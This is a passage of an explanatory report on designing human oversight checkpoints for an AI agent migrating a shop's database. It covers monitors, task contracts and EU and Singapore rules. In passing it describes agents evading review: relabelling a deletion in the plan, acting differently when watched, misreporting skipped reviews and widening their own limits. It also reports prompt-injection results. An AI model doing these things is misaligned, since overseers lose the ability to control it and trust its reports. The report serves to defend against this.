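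These results support keeping valid approvals and cancelling outdated ones, but the artificial cases favour a system designed for this kind of change. Fixed rules answered the approval requests, so the tests left out reviewers who get tired or approve out of habit. The tasks were much shorter than a weekend migration, and their developers had specified in advance which facts mattered. A direct test would have people oversee agents on the same long tasks with either fixed or regenerated checkpoints, introduce obstacles such as a full disk, and count harmful actions and interruptions.

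## Which checkpoints should stay fixed, and who may change the rest?

Until somebody runs that test, the choice between fixed and regenerated checkpoints rests on arguments and partial evidence. Regenerating checkpoints lets software choose during the run when a person should step in. This helps when a plan fails, but the company then depends on the software to choose well and loses some advantages of a fixed list.

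### What fixed checkpoints do well

Fixed checkpoints are easy to audit. On Monday, an auditor can check the log against Friday's list for an approval before each listed step, without understanding how the agent works. With regenerated checkpoints, the auditor also has to consider whether any were missing. If the software raised no checkpoints on Saturday, the auditor must reconstruct what it had detected and decide whether it should have called the engineer.

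An easy audit may not prove much, though. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. The Monday audit is a checklist, so it shows that somebody pressed "approve" but not whether they thought about the decision.

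A fixed list also makes responsibility clearer. The company knows on Friday that someone must decide about the traffic switch on Sunday night, so it can name that person and make sure they are awake. If software instead creates a checkpoint at nine on Saturday morning, the right person may be on a plane. If it creates none and the agent deletes the snapshots, the engineer, the software's developer and whoever set the limits can all blame each other. The company could avoid this by agreeing beforehand who answers each kind of request and who maintains the triggers.

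Third, the agent can't influence when a fixed review happens. A review set for noon on Saturday takes place whatever the agent has done or reported. This advantage applies only partly to checkpoints tied to plan steps, because an agent that never reaches the traffic switch never triggers the checkpoint before it.

Such a review can also catch a problem that doesn't set off an alarm. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, half of the faults had been introduced by 18% of the way through, so a review at the quarter mark would have come after at least half of them. However, an engineer can't know in advance how long a run will take, so they have to guess when the quarter mark will come.

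If an agent behaves differently when it expects a review, predictable reviews may not show how it behaves at other times. Software could choose review times at random and hide them from the agent, but the engineer would then have to be available at odd hours.

### Do rules about actions survive a change of plan?

Action-type rules should last longer than plan-step checkpoints, because a command keeps its type whichever step it belongs to. Here is how one of each would work during the migration:

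| What the agent does | Plan-step checkpoint before the final deletion | Rule to ask before any delete command on the old host |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the snapshots to free disk space | No stop | Stop |
| Reorders the plan and deletes the old database on Saturday | Stop only if the agent recognises the step | Stop |
| Deletes the remains of a failed copy | No stop, and none needed | Needless stop |
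| Overwrites the snapshots with empty files | No stop | No stop, because this isn't a delete command |
| Runs a Python script that deletes the snapshots | No stop | No stop, if the rule covers only typed commands |

The rule does better in the first two cases, where the agent has changed its plan. The other three show that it isn't enough for a rule to keep working when the plan changes, because the type of command also has to match the harm the engineer is worried about.

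An action's harm often depends on its target and the target's condition. For example, the snapshots become expendable once the company has a tested copy elsewhere.

Permission to run any Python program creates a bigger gap, because one line of Python can delete a folder, and the harness detects only that the agent started Python.

A more reliable method is to enforce the rule where the effect happens. The engineer could give the agent a login that can't delete or overwrite anything on the old host. Any attempt to do so with that login would fail, whether it came from a script or a typed command, and whatever the plan. The engineer would unlock a second login for the final deletion. This works only if the agent can't obtain more powerful credentials by another route.

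### Can the agent's description of its plan hide a checkpoint?

During regeneration, the agent writes out its remaining steps, which gives it some control over when it has to consult anyone. If it writes "free up disk space" instead of "delete the snapshots", the software might not mark a checkpoint there.

An agent could do this without intending to deceive. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or about 54% of all runs, the agents left users with a misleading picture by either claiming a complete review or not disclosing the gap.

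The best reply is to let the agent's description add checkpoints but never remove them. The harness can still stop the deletion command when the agent issues it, even if the agent called it something else in the plan. The engineer loses the early warning but keeps the snapshots. This works less well when harm builds up through ordinary commands, such as when the agent sends each new order only to the new host.

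A separate check also helps if an outsider has manipulated the agent. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time when Codex's automatic reviewer checked its actions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, so the Claude result is weak evidence that the check helps.

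### Should the agent's confidence decide?

An agent can also influence when it is reviewed through the confidence it reports. Calibrating that confidence, so that the agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80%, may not be enough of a safeguard. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a calibrated score can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If an agent gets 80% of its steps right and reports 80% confidence on every step, it is perfectly calibrated, but the engineer still doesn't know which steps to check.

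A score that predicts failure may still be a poor guide to when a person should step in. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The researchers replayed an agent's run to a chosen point and tried three options from there: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert planning program, or quit. Success was worth 1 point, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for handing over the task and for each step taken.

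The researchers estimated the risk of failure from features of the run so far, including the agent's stated confidence. When the estimate was above 0.7, handing over was the best option 46% of the time and quitting 48%. A high estimate showed that the agent was in trouble, but was little help in predicting whether intervention would rescue the task.

Calibration didn't solve this. Adjusting a confidence score cut its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, yet the resulting decisions still scored 0.318 points below the best option on average, the same as before. The adjustment kept the situations in the same order. For example, if two situations' scores change from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 now separates them just as 0.85 did before.

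Predicting how well a handover would turn out worked much better than predicting whether the agent would fail. With the same features and the same kind of model, it cut the average loss from 0.513 to 0.094 points. In a later test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on the results of handovers used the helper in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. A controller that reacted to the risk of failure used the helper in 48% and succeeded in 37%.

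For the migration, this suggests that the agent should call the engineer when the engineer can improve the outcome. A full disk and a corrupted source file might carry the same risk of failure. The engineer can solve the disk problem by offering backup storage, but may be unable to repair the file. If the file can't be repaired, the agent should stop and leave the old database in service.

The study's agents were small models, and the helper was never a person. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions. To train the controller, the researchers had to try every option from the same starting point, which an engineer could do in a practice migration but not on a live database. Still, the results are a good reason to keep a required checkpoint even when confidence is high.

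### What a monitor isn't built to detect

A monitor covers only the facts and events that its designers included, so it would miss an unrecorded need such as the colleague's report on Tuesday. The obvious remedy is a second monitor, but its value depends on what it catches among the first one's misses:

`chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses what the first missed`

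If two monitors each miss 10% of dangers and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of dangers get past both. If the second monitor misses 80% of the dangers that got past the first, 8% get past both, and the second adds very little.

Monitors are likely to make the same mistakes when they use the same information. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling them exploited a shared source of evidence. Counting the independent sources that supported a payment, instead of the monitors that voted for it, cut the rate of blocking correct payments from 7.4% to 0.9% with no loss of safety.

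If the first monitor for the migration checks the agent's commands, the second should check something else. It could count the orders in both databases, or try to connect to the new host from outside the company.

The best way to catch dangers that nobody thought to measure is to keep some reviews at fixed times. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent reviewer reading the evidence that agents had ignored could have caught the problem in 74% of the 95 failed runs, compared with 33% for human review. These figures came from a language model's reading of the logs, and nobody reran the tasks with the reviewers in place. The human review figure is especially uncertain because no people took part in the original runs.

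### Small changes that add up

The engineer could approve a series of sensible revisions and end up with a task nobody would have approved at the start. Suppose any change that lengthens the migration by more than 20% needs approval, and the software compares each plan with the one before it. If the agent makes eight revisions that each add 10%, none triggers a checkpoint, but a 48-hour migration now takes 103 hours. If the software had compared each plan with the first one, the second revision would have triggered a checkpoint, because the total increase would have reached 21%.

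The software should measure changes against what a person last approved in full. It should also limit totals, such as how many records the agent may delete during the entire run. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends several layers of limits for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". The outer layers restrict access to files and networks, the rate of requests and the total budget.

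Totals don't cover every kind of change. The agent might propose leaving out one old table, then postponing a test, then keeping both hosts running for another week. An engineer who has agreed to the first two may approve the third out of habit. After several revisions, it would be safer to show the engineer the original purpose beside the whole current plan and ask whether the company still wants this migration.

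### What to fix at the start

These replies all need something stable against which the software can compare the agent's work. Wang and colleagues describe a task contract that people fix before the run, so that the standard for success stays the same while the plan changes. It has five parts, which the engineer could fill in like this:

| Part of the contract | For the migration |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The new host holds all customer data and serves all customers |
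| Outside the task | Upgrading the shop's software or tidying old records |
| Evidence of success | Matching record counts, passed tests and a backup that the company has restored |
| Limits | No outside access to the data, and no order stored only on the new host without approval |
| Authority | The agent chooses how to copy, and the engineer approves the switch and any permanent deletion |

None of this depends on the order of the steps. Such a contract could have covered the problem in 67% of the failed runs, according to the same retrospective reading of the logs.

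A contract can also preserve a mistake. In 13 of the 95 runs, the fault arose during task setup. Usually a managing agent had given its team a garbled or different task, which a contract in the user's own words might have prevented. But in four runs, the original instructions were defective, and making them harder to change would only have kept the agent following them. Someone must therefore be able to change the contract during the run.

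Prohibitions need the firmest protection. Huang and Zhou recommend checking for forbidden actions first, then allowing low-risk actions, and sending everything else to a person. This order prevents a broad permission from overriding a prohibition. Regenerated checkpoints belong in the last group, where the right time to ask a person depends on the situation.

Auto mode's absolute refusals, such as the one against sending secrets outside the company, work in a similar way. Anthropic lets organisations add their own, which also hold against requests from their own staff. The agent cannot override these refusals, but a user can get around them by leaving auto mode, as an engineer in a hurry might well do.

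With the contract in place, the engineer can leave the timing of most reviews open. A few should stay fixed: the approval of the contract, a stop just before any irreversible action, and an occasional scheduled review.

### Who may change a checkpoint?

A system called Progent, which Wang and colleagues describe, can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. The same principle would work for checkpoints:

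| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Add a checkpoint or hold one earlier | The agent, the monitoring software or a person |
| Cancel an approval whose facts have changed | The monitoring software or a person |
| Move a checkpoint to fit a new plan | The monitoring software, if it still comes before the same decision |
| Remove a checkpoint or widen a limit | The overseer |
| Change the purpose or the forbidden actions | Whoever is responsible for the whole task |

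The last two rows may involve different people. The engineer can judge whether to copy a table in pieces, but the shop's owner may have to decide whether losing an hour of orders is acceptable.

Even tightening control requires care, because a sudden halt during the traffic switch can do harm and extra checkpoints use up the engineer's attention. The agent could save minor questions for the next review, as long as it stops immediately for anything irreversible.

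The person's decision also has to reach the harness through an account the agent can't use. Otherwise, an agent working under the engineer's name could widen its own limits, and the log would show an ordinary human approval, as it did at Bashi AI.

### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as amended, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, override its output, stop it in a safe state, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

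The provider has to identify the oversight measures before selling the system or putting it into service, but doesn't have to set a timetable of checkpoints. A provider could plausibly offer a regeneration procedure as one of the measures, but would still have to show that people can oversee the system effectively.

The article contains one mandatory checkpoint. When certain systems identify a person from biometric data, such as a face, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The checkpoint applies to a kind of action whenever it occurs, so a change of plan would not remove it.

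These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them by amending the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers the whole part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an EEAS statement on the EU's final decision. An online shop's database migration would probably not count as high-risk even then.

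The 2026 Singapore Consensus is non-binding guidance from researchers, companies and public bodies. Its Principle 10 calls for structured human decisions at "defined intervention points", which should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The principle also accepts continuous monitoring, batch reviews and AI-assisted oversight, so oversight need not follow a fixed schedule. It advises developers to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, rather than set its autonomy permanently.

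Principle 10 also cites a Singapore government framework under which organisations should define checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. An organisation can write all four into its rules before a run without knowing at which step each will apply.

So neither Article 14 nor Principle 10 requires checkpoints to be fixed in advance at particular steps of the plan. They don't specify who may move a checkpoint during a run, so the company has to decide this before the agent starts.
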